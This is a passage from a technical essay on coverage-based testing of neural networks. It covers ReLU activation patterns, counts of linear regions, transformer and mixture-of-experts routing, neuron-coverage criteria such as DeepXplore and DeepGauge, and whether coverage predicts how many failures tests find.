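The number of tests needed to cover all t-way combinations of n parameters with v values each grows in proportion to v^t log n. Going from 10 parameters to 100 therefore only roughly doubles the number of tests, while raising t by one multiplies it by roughly v. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo consider a device with 20 inputs that each have 10 values, which gives 10^20 settings. One tool covers all pairs in 180 tests. They estimate that all four-way combinations would take about 20,000 tests, and the same rule of thumb gives at least two million for six-way combinations.

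### What the guarantee depends on

Testing all t-way combinations is equivalent to exhaustive testing only if no failure needs more than t conditions, and nobody knows in advance whether this is true. Kuhn and his co-authors suggest using the history of similar software to choose t. They also warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events, because an ordinary covering array covers combinations of values, not sequences of events.

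Testers also need a list of the parameters and a small number of values for each. When a parameter has a large range, they divide the range into classes and assume the program treats all values in a class alike. In the version of the division example that fails at x = 3, a tester might divide x into negative numbers, zero and positive numbers, and use 10 to represent the positive ones. A covering array would then test the combination "a true, b true, x positive" only with x = 10, and so miss the fault.

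Each test needs an oracle, a way to tell whether the program behaved correctly. Testers can look for crashes, or add checks to the code that compare its results with a specification. The NIST guide cites work on smart cards in which such checks, combined with covering arrays, found 80 to 90% of errors.

These assumptions are often reasonable for a program with ten options and a written specification, but they are doubtful for a neural network that labels photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, usually with 256 possible values each. Covering every three-way combination of those values would take at least 256^3 (almost 17 million) images, and most would look like random noise unless someone designed them to resemble photographs. Testers could instead list features such as weather and lighting, but without a specification, they could not check whether the list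 was complete.

We also have little reason to expect that only six pixels matter at once. A neuron adds up weighted contributions from many inputs, so a wrong label can result from thousands of small differences, none of which would matter alone. No one has an exact rule for which arrangements of pixels show a cat, so a person usually has to decide the right label for each new image.

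## Lines, branches and paths in a neural network

The code that runs a neural network does almost the same thing for every input. For a basic ReLU network, the code can be as short as this, where x is a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image.

```
function run(network, x)
    for each layer in network:
        x = layer.weights * x + layer.constants
        x = max(0, x)
    return x
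```

The loop runs once per layer, usually leaving out the max step in the last one. The number of layers never changes, so a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a lorry execute the same lines in the same order. One test therefore gives 100% statement coverage. It would still do so if someone replaced all the trained weights with random numbers, which would make the network useless. The weights hold what the network has learned, but a coverage tool treats them as data.

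Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that the libraries that carry out the multiplication may contain many branches, but that many of these depend on the sizes of the matrices. The design of the network determines those sizes, so different inputs will often take the same branches in this code too.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of 15 networks, three for each of five tasks. They recorded the line coverage of the Python code and the neuron coverage, which is roughly the share of neurons that at least one test activates strongly. They counted a neuron as strongly activated if its output exceeded 0.75, after rescaling outputs to between 0 and 1 in layers that had a different range.

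| Task | Neurons per network | Line coverage | Neuron coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading handwritten digits | 52 to 268 | 100% | 25.7 to 33.1% |
| Labelling photographs | 14,888 to 94,059 | 100% | 0.3 to 1.5% |
| Steering a car | 844 to 1,560 | 100% | 2.5 to 3.9% |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 402 to 802 | 100% | 17.3 to 19.8% |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 102 to 402 | 100% | 10 to 28.6% |

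For most of the networks, a single random input was enough for 100% line coverage. Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how thorough a test suite is. Their case against line coverage is convincing, because a measure can't be used to distinguish good test suites from bad ones if every suite scores 100%. But the experiment doesn't show that neuron coverage can be used to distinguish them either. Any measure whose maximum is hard to reach would have produced low scores here, even a useless one.

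### Treating each ReLU as a branch

Pei and colleagues note that neural networks have no explicit branches. But a ReLU behaves in one of two ways, so a programmer can write it as a branch. In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) translate a trained ReLU network into an ordinary program in which each neuron ends with a decision.

```
if total > 0:
    output = total
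else:
    output = 0
```

The translated program computes the same function as the original, but it has two branches per neuron. A neuron is on if its total is positive and off otherwise. As *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) observes, the input determines which ReLUs are on, so every input follows exactly one path. The list of which neurons are on and off along that path is the activation pattern. (One test gives full branch coverage of the version with "max" and usually much less of the version with "if", although the two are the same network. Branch coverage of a network therefore depends on how someone chose to write it down.)

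Each path through a ReLU network computes a linear formula, which a path through an ordinary program need not do. A neuron that is on passes on its total unchanged, and a neuron that is off contributes nothing. So for all inputs with the same activation pattern, the network's nested weighted sums simplify to a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. These inputs form a linear region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that every such region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two inputs in the region stays inside it. On a real computer, rounding makes the formula only approximately linear.

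### Three tests that cover every path and miss a fault

The following network has one input x and two ReLU neurons.

- h1 = max(0, x)
- h2 = max(0, x − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

The network puts x in class A when y is above 0.5. Suppose the intended rule is that every x above 0.5 belongs to class A. Two neurons have four possible on-off patterns, but only three can occur here. The neuron h2 can't be on while h1 is off, because that would require x to be both above 1 and at most 0.

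| Inputs | h1 | h2 | Formula for y | Network gives class A | Class A is correct | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x at most 0 | off | off | 0 | never | never | x = −1, y = 0 |
| x above 0, at most 1 | on | off | x | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | x = 0.75, y = 0.75 |
| x above 1 | on | on | 2 − x | below 1.5 | always | x = 1.2, y = 0.8 |

The tests at −1, 0.75 and 1.2 all pass. They turn each neuron both on and off and follow all three feasible paths, so statement, branch and path coverage are 100%. Yet at x = 2 the network computes y = 0, which wrongly excludes the input from class A. It makes the same mistake on every input from 1.5 upwards.

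The test at 1.2 misses this because a decision boundary, a place where the network's answer changes, crosses the region at 1.5. A single test can show whether the network is right throughout a region only if no decision boundary crosses the region and the correct answer is the same everywhere in it. The first region meets both conditions, so the test at −1 is enough there. The second region has a boundary at 0.5, where it should be, but the test at 0.75 doesn't establish that, because it would also pass if the boundary were at 0.7.

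A second test in the same region can reveal the fault without running an input that fails. At x = 1.4 the network computes y = 0.6. A tester who knows that 1.2 and 1.4 have the same activation pattern can draw a straight line through the two values of y and find that it drops to 0.5 at x = 1.5. The tester needs the values of y because both tests give class A. With d inputs instead of one, finding the formula for y in a region takes d + 1 suitably placed tests, or 785 for an image of 784 pixels. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the formula directly, which is how some methods of proving properties of networks begin.

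Even the class labels support a limited conclusion about untested inputs. Within a region, the inputs that the network assigns to one class form a convex set, so if it assigns both 1.2 and 1.4 to class A, it also assigns everything between them to class A. Passing the same number of tests on a path through an ordinary program wouldn't guarantee this. But the guarantee only covers inputs that lie between tested inputs in the same region, and the fault in the example lies outside that range.

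Gopinath and colleagues found the same problem in a network trained to read handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, one per pixel, followed by four layers of ten neurons. They started with an image of a 3 that the network labelled correctly, replaced the value of one pixel with a symbol, and asked a solver for a value that would change the label but keep the activation pattern. They tried the pixels in order and succeeded on the 346th. Turning that pixel black made the network label the image as an 8, and no other single pixel worked.

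They then tried pairs chosen from the 39 pixels that mattered most to the network's formula for a 3. Of the 741 pairs, 93 could change the label without changing the activation pattern, and 55 of those didn't include the pixel that worked alone, so both pixels had to change. A tester who counts activation patterns would treat all of these altered images as repeats of the original test. The network was only 92% accurate, compared with 98 to 99% for the digit networks that Pei and colleagues tested. A more accurate network might have fewer such pixels, but counting its activation patterns still wouldn't reveal them.

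### How many paths a network can have

Full path coverage is also unachievable for almost any network of useful size. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n activation patterns, since each ReLU is either on or off. Many of these patterns may be infeasible, as in the example.

For a network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of ReLUs between the input and the output, geometry gives a tighter limit. With one input, each neuron switches at one point, and n points divide a line into n + 1 intervals. With two inputs, each neuron switches along a straight line in the plane. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, which cut it into k pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Adding this up for three lines gives 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 regions, so at least one of the eight patterns never occurs. In general, with d inputs, the maximum is

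C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this result from a 1975 work by Thomas Zaslavsky.

For 100 neurons and two inputs, the formula gives 5,051 regions, while 2^100 is about 10^30. But when there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum is exactly 2^n, so the formula no longer lowers the count. This is common with images. Ten neurons that each receive 784 pixels can have all 1,024 patterns if the pixels may take any value.

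Montúfar and colleagues show that extra layers can multiply the number of regions, because a layer can fold its input. As x goes from 0 to 1, the formula 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. It turns both 0.2 and 0.8 into 0.4, so whatever the next layer does to 0.4 is repeated at both points in the original input. Each further folding layer doubles the number of repetitions.

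Nine folding layers of two neurons each produce 512 copies. A tenth layer of two neurons can cut each copy into three, which makes 1,536 regions with 20 neurons. The same 20 neurons in one layer could make at most 21. More generally, for d inputs and L layers of n neurons, where n is a multiple of d, Montúfar and colleagues prove that the largest possible number of regions is at least

(n/d)^(d(L−1)) × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,d)].

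### How many paths trained networks use

The folding network needs carefully chosen weights, and training doesn't seem to produce anything like them. Hanin and Rolnick prove an upper limit on the average number of regions in a given volume of input space, under some assumptions about how the weights vary. Their argument suggests that a typical network with n neurons in total and d inputs has at most about n^d/d! regions, however many layers it has.

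Along a straight line through the input space, a new region begins whenever a neuron switches on or off. For the number of regions to grow exponentially with depth, individual neurons would have to switch many times along the line. This requires either that their totals swing up and down over a wide range, or that the constants be set precisely enough for small swings to switch the neurons. Randomly initialised networks rarely meet either condition, and training appears to have trouble producing them.

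To check this, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons, 96 in total. On handwritten digits, they counted about 96 regions along each line through the input space throughout training. In another experiment, the networks had to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task where more regions should help. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, while the upper limit is 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28. The networks started near 4,608 regions and gained some as they memorised more points, but never exceeded the prediction by more than a small factor.

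The small numbers come from lines and planes, and counting in more dimensions quickly becomes too slow. When a network has no more neurons than inputs, as with the 96 neurons and 784 pixels here, the theorem's limit is again 2^n. For a network with 10,000 neurons and 784 inputs, n^d/d! is about 10^1,200. Realistic images occupy a small part of the input space, so the number of patterns that matter in practice is presumably much lower, but nobody knows what it is for a typical network.

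Without knowing how many patterns are feasible, a tester can count the patterns a test suite has visited but can't turn the count into a percentage. Checking whether one particular pattern is feasible is easy, because it only requires solving a set of linear inequalities. But Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that no efficient algorithm can count all the feasible patterns in general, even for one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, under similar assumptions, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee an estimate within an exponential factor of the true number.

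Stargalla and colleagues also found six different definitions of a linear region in the literature. Some count activation patterns, while others merge neighbouring regions that have the same formula. In one of their examples, a network with six ReLUs has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition.

### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers, and much of the above doesn't apply to them. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Some of its layers resemble the ones described above, but they often use a smooth function such as GELU instead of ReLU. GELU outputs about 0.84 for an input of 1 and about −0.16 for an input of −1, with no point at which it switches off. A tester can still pick a threshold and record which neurons exceed it, but two inputs with the same record no longer share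 a linear formula, so the guarantee about inputs between two tests no longer holds.

The other main component is attention, which lets the model combine information from different tokens. For each token, the model calculates a score for every token it may draw on, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The weights change smoothly with the input and never quite reach zero, so there is no natural point at which the calculation switches from one route to another.

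Odena and Goodfellow noted in 2018 that one family of coverage measures designed for ReLU networks had no obvious extension to attention. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) derives limits on the number of linear regions, but for an idealised transformer with piecewise linear attention. Those limits don't apply to path counts in the models people use.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Some transformers do contain real branches. In a mixture-of-experts model, certain layers contain several alternative networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The model runs only the k experts with the highest scores. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) describes the most common version, in which each score is a weighted sum of the numbers representing the token. Flat boundaries then divide the space of possible tokens into regions, one for each set of k experts that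 the router can select. With 16 experts and k = 4, a single layer has up to 1,820 such sets. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) contrasts this routing with dense gating, which changes smoothly because it averages over all the experts.

The boundaries between these regions deserve a tester's attention. In a ReLU network, the formulas for neighbouring regions agree where they meet, so the output never jumps. But when a token crosses a routing boundary, the model switches to another expert that may compute something quite different, so the output can change abruptly.

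*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) studies the sequence of experts that a token uses from the first layer to the last, called an expert path. The paper counts only the top-scoring expert in each layer. A model with 24 such layers and 16 experts in each has 16^24 possible paths, or about 10^29. This equals 2^96, the limit for the 96 ReLUs above. Large training runs use around 10^13 tokens, so even if every token followed a different path, training would use about one path in 10^16.

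Covering every expert at least once is much easier. The model has 384 experts, and developers usually add a training penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly among them. A modest amount of varied text would therefore probably use every expert, so this kind of coverage would saturate much as line coverage does.

Gu and colleagues report that tokens cluster in a small fraction of the possible paths, and that some paths specialise in punctuation, names or verbs such as "said". The number of paths in use could still be very large. Over about 7 million tokens, they measured a routing entropy of 22.20 bits, equivalent to about 4.8 million equally common paths. If they calculated this from the observed path frequencies, the highest possible value for a sample of that size is about 22.7 bits, which would mean that no two tokens shared a path. The measurement is so close to this maximum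 that a larger sample might well give a higher value.

A designer can also limit the number of paths. Gu and colleagues built a version in which groups of consecutive layers share a router, and early in training they restricted it to the paths that were most common at that point. With 500 paths, it averaged 48.86% on a set of language tasks, versus 48.71% without the restriction. It scored 48.18% with 100 paths and 46.22% with 10. A test suite could easily cover 500 expert paths, but an enormous number of inputs would still share each one. Two correct outputs on the same path wouldn't guarantee anything about the inputs between them, because the calculation along an expert path includes attention.

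## Coverage measures built for neural networks

One test is usually enough for full line coverage of a neural network, and covering every activation pattern is impractical, so researchers have looked for measures in between. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies and lists several dozen such measures. Most divide the network's internal behaviour into a finite list of items, such as "neuron 12 is on", and give the share that a test suite has reached. They differ in what counts as an item and in how many settings the user has to choose.

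The following activations, from one layer of four neurons, are enough to try out most of them.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Test 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

### Single neurons

Neuron coverage comes from DeepXplore, the testing tool that Pei and colleagues built. It counts a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

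neuron coverage = neurons that exceed t on at least one test ÷ all neurons

In the example, neuron coverage is 75% at a threshold of 0, because neuron 3 is the only one that never rises above 0. Coverage falls to 50% at a threshold of 0.5 and 25% at 0.75. Pei and colleagues argue that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input. If so, a neuron that stays inactive points to a learned feature that the tests have not exercised.

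The user also has to decide whether to rescale the activations. When a layer's outputs fall outside the range from 0 to 1, Pei and colleagues subtract the layer's lowest output on that test and divide by the difference between its highest and lowest. In the example, this would change the activations on test 2 to 0.33, 1, 0 and 0.67, and raise coverage at a threshold of 0.75 from 25% to 50%. The most active neuron in a rescaled layer always gets the value 1, so it counts as covered even if the whole layer responds weakly.

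Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replace the single threshold with a range for each neuron. They run the training data through the finished network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation. For k-multisection coverage, they divide this range into k equal sections:

k-multisection coverage = sections reached, added up over all neurons ÷ (k × number of neurons)

Suppose every neuron in the example has a range of 0 to 1, and k is 2. Neurons 1 and 2 reach both halves of their range, and neurons 3 and 4 reach only the lower half, so coverage is 6 of 8 sections, or 75%. With k = 10, the same two tests reach 7 of 40 sections, or 17.5%.

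This shows how thoroughly the tests exercise each neuron's normal behaviour. Two further measures look for activations that the training data never produced:

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) ÷ (2 × number of neurons)

strong activation coverage = neurons pushed above their range ÷ number of neurons

If the training range had been 0 to 0.8 for every neuron, only the 0.9 in test 1 would be outside it. Boundary coverage would be 1 out of 8 and strong activation coverage 1 out of 4. The user can widen the range, for example by one standard deviation on each side, so that only more extreme activations count.

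Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. Ma and colleagues also count the different patterns of top-k neurons across all layers. They expect the most active neurons to be the most informative about what the network is doing. In the example, neurons 1 and 2 are each the most active on one test, so top-1 coverage is 50% and there are two patterns. For k = 3, coverage is 75% but there is only one pattern, because neurons 1, 2 and 4 are the top three on both tests.

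### Combinations of neurons

Full neuron coverage doesn't require any two neurons to be active at the same time. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, therefore apply the idea behind covering arrays to the neurons in a layer. Their tool, DeepCT, treats each neuron as a switch that is on when its activation is above 0. Any t neurons have 2^t on-off combinations, which gives two measures:

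dense coverage = combinations that occurred ÷ (2^t × number of groups of t neurons)

sparse coverage = groups in which all 2^t combinations occurred ÷ number of groups

The four neurons in the example form six pairs with 24 on/off combinations in total. Neurons 1, 2 and 4 are on in both tests and neuron 3 is off, so the tests cover only one combination per pair. Dense two-way coverage is therefore 6 out of 24, or 25%, and sparse coverage is zero. The second test adds no coverage, although neuron 2 is six times as active as in the first.

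Criteria based on MC/DC concern the effect of one neuron on another. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Covering a pair of neurons in adjacent layers takes two tests, and coverage is the share of pairs covered. The table shows what has to change between the two tests. "Switches" means that a neuron goes from on to off or the reverse.

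| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-sign | Switches | None switches | Switches |
| Value-sign | Changes value without switching | None switches | Switches |
| Sign-value | Switches | None switches | Changes value without switching |
| Value-value | Changes value without switching | None switches | Changes value without switching |

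The user decides how large a change in value must be to count. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to grow at least twofold for sign-value coverage and fivefold for value-value coverage, and they acknowledge that these choices are experimental. An item can also pair two groups of neurons instead of two single neurons.

Sign-sign coverage is the closest to MC/DC, but it doesn't isolate one cause in the same way. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, three neurons feed a decision neuron whose total is 2·h1 − 7·h2 + h3. In the first test, h1, h2 and h3 are 0.4, 0 and 0, so the total is 0.8 and the decision neuron is on. In the second test, they are 0, 2 and 0, so the total is −14 and the decision neuron is off. The definition treats a neuron whose total is exactly 0 as on, so the second neuron is on in both tests and only the first counts as having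 switched. The pair therefore counts as covered, with the first neuron as the condition, even though h2 also changed.

But the second neuron caused the change, because its rise from 0 to 2 subtracted 14 from the total. The first neuron's drop from 0.4 to 0 would by itself have lowered the total only to 0, which still counts as on. In ordinary MC/DC, a condition is only ever true or false, so holding the other conditions fixed leaves them completely unchanged, whereas a neuron that stays on can still change by any amount.

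### Decision paths

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, object that it is unclear how measures such as neuron coverage relate to the way a network reaches its answer. Their own measure, neuron path coverage, uses the neurons that contribute most to the answer. To find these neurons, Xie and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's score for its chosen class backwards through the layers, so that the shares in each layer add up to the score. In each layer, they then add neurons to the path, starting with the largest share, until the combined share exceeds a fraction α of the score. If the score is 10 and a layer's shares are 6, 3, 2 and −1, then α = 0.8 puts the first two neurons on the path, because 6 is below the threshold of 8 and 6 + 3 is above it.

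They find such a path for every training example and sort the paths of each class into k groups. They merge each group into a typical path, which keeps the neurons that appear in more than a fraction β of the group. To score a new test, they compare its path with every typical path for the class that the network predicts. The similarity in each layer is the number of neurons on both paths divided by the number on at least one of them. They divide the scale from 0 to 1 into m buckets:

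path coverage = buckets reached ÷ (number of classes × k × number of layers × m)

A second version uses the distance between activations along the path instead of the overlap between paths.

Xie and colleagues choose α, β and k by setting the neurons on a path to zero and checking whether the prediction changes. In a network for small photographs, with α = 0.8, paths contained on average 13.3% of each layer's neurons. Zeroing them changed every prediction, while zeroing all the other neurons changed only 1.5%. The result was less clear-cut in a network for larger photographs, where paths contained 52% of the neurons at the same setting and zeroing the rest changed about 14% of predictions.

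### Distance from the training data

Surprise coverage compares a test's activations with those that the training data produced. Guo and colleagues attribute it to Kim and colleagues, who argue that a good test suite should range from inputs much like the training data to very different ones. Each test gets a surprise score. The likelihood-based version measures how improbable the test's activations are, given the training activations, and the distance-based version measures how far away they are. The user sets an upper limit for the score and divides the range up to that limit into buckets:

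surprise coverage = buckets that contain at least one test's score ÷ number of buckets

As a simplified example, suppose test 1 in the table of activations is the only training example, and surprise is the straight-line distance from it. Test 2 scores √(0.7² + 0.5² + 0² + 0.1²), or about 0.87. With an upper limit of 2 and ten buckets, this score falls in the fifth bucket, so coverage is 10%. When Xie and colleagues compared their measure with surprise coverage, they used 1,000 buckets, with an upper limit of 2 for the distance-based version and 2,000 for the likelihood-based one. The user also has to choose which layer to measure.

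### Using coverage to generate tests

Coverage can guide the search for new tests. DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task, and starts from an input that all of them put in the same class. It picks one of the networks at random, along with a neuron that no test has activated yet. It then changes the input to increase

(the other networks' scores for the class) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's score) + λ₂ × (the neuron's activation)

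Suppose three networks each give a photograph a score of 0.9 for "car", and the neuron's activation is 0. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the values Pei and colleagues used for images, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. A darker version of the photograph might score 0.8 on two networks and 0.3 on the chosen one, and raise the neuron's activation to 2. The total would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5.

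To find such a version, DeepXplore calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It repeatedly changes the input to increase the total, within limits such as changing only the brightness. When the networks disagree, it saves the input, updates its record of covered neurons and moves on to another starting input.

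The disagreement serves as an oracle. If the networks give different answers and only one answer can be right, at least one network is wrong, so no person has to label the image. But the tool can't detect a mistake that all the networks make.

Pei and colleagues tested the coverage term by running DeepXplore three times with λ₂ = 1 and three times with λ₂ = 0, on 2,000 images of digits each time. The term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. With the term on, the tool found about 10 to 14% fewer inputs on which the networks disagreed, but they report that these inputs were more diverse. They measured diversity as the average distance between a generated image and the image it started from. A higher average means that the term pushed images further from their starting points, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the images differed more from each other.

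Coverage-guided fuzzing can work with a single network. In the loop that Guo and colleagues describe, the tool takes an input from a pool, alters it and measures the coverage of the altered input. If coverage has increased, that input is a promising starting point for further changes. DeepHunter works this way with criteria such as k-multisection coverage. TensorFuzz, Odena and Goodfellow's tool, treats an input as new if a layer's activations are further than a chosen distance from those already recorded. The two tests in the four-neuron example are 0.87 apart, so they would count as two behaviours if the chosen distance were 0.5, but as one if it were 1. The number of behaviours counted this way has no maximum, so it can't be turned into a percentage.

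A fuzzer still needs the right answer for each altered input. Sun and colleagues use the common workaround of assuming that an image very close to a correctly labelled one should get the same label. If the network labels it differently, the altered image is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly, by search, so that the network gets it wrong.

For small ReLU networks, a solver can calculate an input that meets a coverage requirement. Sun and colleagues keep part of an existing test's activation pattern fixed, which makes the relevant activations linear functions of the input. The solver then looks for the input closest to that test that switches the required neurons. DeepCT uses the same approach for missing combinations of neuron activations. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that DeepGauge has no test generation method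 of its own. Its evaluation measured how much coverage rose when adversarial examples were added to ordinary test data.

### Too coarse or too fine

Neuron coverage with a low threshold can reach 100% after very few tests, and from then on it can't distinguish a few dozen tests from a million. Sun and colleagues say that a few inputs from the training data can be enough. DeepXplore reached 100% from between 6 and 35 starting inputs, depending on the task. For the image and driving networks, the 100% excludes the fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, because some neurons in those layers were very hard to activate.

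Raising the threshold lowers neuron coverage. At a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 test images together covered only 58 to 84% of the neurons in Pei and colleagues' three digit-recognition networks.

The DeepGauge criteria have the same problem. The table gives some of Ma and colleagues' results for LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons, on 10,000 images, and for VGG-19, a photograph classifier with 16,168 neurons, on 5,000 images.

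| Criterion | Setting | LeNet-5 | VGG-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-multisection | k = 1,000 | 68.5% | 32.2% |
| k-multisection | k = 10,000 | 37.2% | 13.5% |
| Boundary | Training range | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Boundary | Range widened by one standard deviation on each side | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Top-k | k = 1 | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Top-k | k = 3 | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Top-k patterns | k = 1 | 1,136 patterns | 4,999 patterns |
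| Top-k patterns | k = 3 | 9,684 patterns | 4,999 patterns |

A single test reaches at most one section per neuron, so full k-multisection coverage takes at least k tests. For VGG-19, k = 10,000 gives about 162 million sections. If activations were spread evenly and at random over each neuron's range, covering every section of one neuron would take about 98,000 tests on average, and 5,000 tests would reach about 39% of all sections. Measured coverage was only 13.5%, presumably because activations bunch together in part of the range. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to about 19%.

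A fine-grained measure can also fail to distinguish between tests. On VGG-19, nearly every image produced its own top-k pattern, so counting patterns was almost the same as counting images. *DeepGini* (2019) notes a similar problem with k-multisection coverage. Almost every test reaches one section of each neuron, so almost all tests get the same score when measured individually, and testers can't use the score to choose which to run first.

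For criteria based on pairs of neurons, the number of pairs to cover grows quickly with the size of the network. Two adjacent layers with 1,000 neurons each form a million pairs. Sun and colleagues reached 87 to 100% sign-sign coverage on ten digit-recognition networks, but these had only a few hundred neurons each. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) left sign-sign coverage out of its main experiments because of its "huge costs", and tried it only in a small additional experiment.

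Some items are impossible to reach, like dead code in an ordinary program. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than 0, so if its training range starts at 0, no input can push it below that range. If every neuron is like this, boundary coverage can't exceed 50%. Some combinations are impossible too. In the two-neuron network described earlier, the second neuron can't be on while the first is off, so dense two-way coverage can't exceed 75% and sparse coverage is always zero.

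Neuron path coverage can have many unreachable buckets in small layers. Suppose a layer has ten neurons and a typical path includes three of them. A test's path can share one, two or three neurons with it, and the two paths together can include three to ten neurons, so there are at most 24 possible similarities above zero. Xie and colleagues use 200 buckets, so at least 176 would stay empty in this layer.

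Every section in k-multisection coverage is reachable in an image network with ReLUs, but not necessarily by a sensible image. As the training image that produces a neuron's lowest activation is gradually faded into the one that produces its highest, the activation changes continuously, so it passes through every section. The image that reaches a section the tests missed may be a blend of a lorry and a cat, with no correct label.

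A user can get almost any coverage figure by choosing a different threshold, number of sections or set of layers. A figure is therefore hard to interpret without these settings, and none of the criteria comes with a level at which testing is sufficient. (NLC, a newer measure, avoids such settings by tracking how neurons' activations vary together, but it has no maximum.)

### What a covered neuron stands for

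*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* describes neuron coverage as an adaptation of statement coverage. The main argument for statement coverage, that tests can't reveal a mistake in code they never run, applies only partly to neurons. A ReLU neuron that stays at 0 on every test contributes nothing to any output, so the tests provide no evidence about its outgoing weights. That supports counting a neuron as covered when its output exceeds 0. If the threshold is 0.75 instead, an uncovered neuron may have affected the output of every test. An activation of 0.4 with an outgoing weight of 10 adds 4 to the next neuron's total, while an activation of 0.9 with a weight of 0.1 adds only 0.09.

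Thresholds above 0 have a further problem, because the size of a ReLU neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. In the example, doubling neuron 4's constant and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights would not change the network's output for any input. But the neuron's activations would rise from 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.8, so the same tests would give 75% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5 instead of 50%. The change would not affect k-multisection coverage, because the neuron's training range would double too.

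Pei and colleagues offer evidence that activations reflect what is in the image. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and images of different digits shared 46. A suite that includes all ten digits will therefore tend to cover more neurons than a suite with only one. But a tester can count the digits in a suite without looking inside the network. Pei and colleagues also acknowledge that a neuron doesn't always correspond to a particular feature.

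Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, covering each one separately could miss the kind of fault used to motivate the measure. The motivating example is a hypothetical network with one neuron for "nose" and another for "red", which mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. An ordinary face covers the first neuron and a red car covers the second. Both tests pass and both neurons count as covered, but neither test includes a face with a red nose. Two-way coverage would require a test in which both neurons are on together, provided they are in the same layer.

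An important difference from ordinary software is that no requirement specifies what a particular neuron should do. Testers therefore can't check a neuron's output against a requirement, as aviation guidance calls for with code, and can only check the network's final answer. Neuron path coverage focuses on the neurons that produced that answer, but it derives its typical paths from the trained network. If the network learned to recognise lorries by the road beneath them, the neurons that respond to roads will be on the typical path for lorries.

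A tester can also use the condition on an uncovered program branch to write a test. If the branch begins "if altitude is 0", the tester can look up what the program should do at that altitude. For an uncovered neuron, the tester has only a list of weights. A search may find an image that activates the neuron, but someone still has to decide what the image shows and whether the network will ever receive a similar one.

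## Whether higher neuron coverage finds more failures

Researchers designed coverage measures for neural networks hoping that test suites with higher coverage would find more failures. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) quotes several of the early claims. Pei and colleagues considered neuron coverage a good measure of how comprehensive a test suite is, and said that retraining a network on inputs generated by DeepXplore improved its accuracy by up to 3%. Ma and colleagues wrote that higher coverage on the DeepGauge criteria potentially indicates a higher chance of detecting defects. For surprise coverage, the reported improvement from retraining was up to 77.5% in accuracy on adversarial examples.

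As evidence, Ma and colleagues reported that coverage rose when they added adversarial examples to ordinary test images. This is weaker than it sounds, because adding tests can never lower coverage on their criteria. It also shows only that inputs which cause failures can raise coverage, while a tester needs evidence that raising coverage finds failures.

### The search or the coverage

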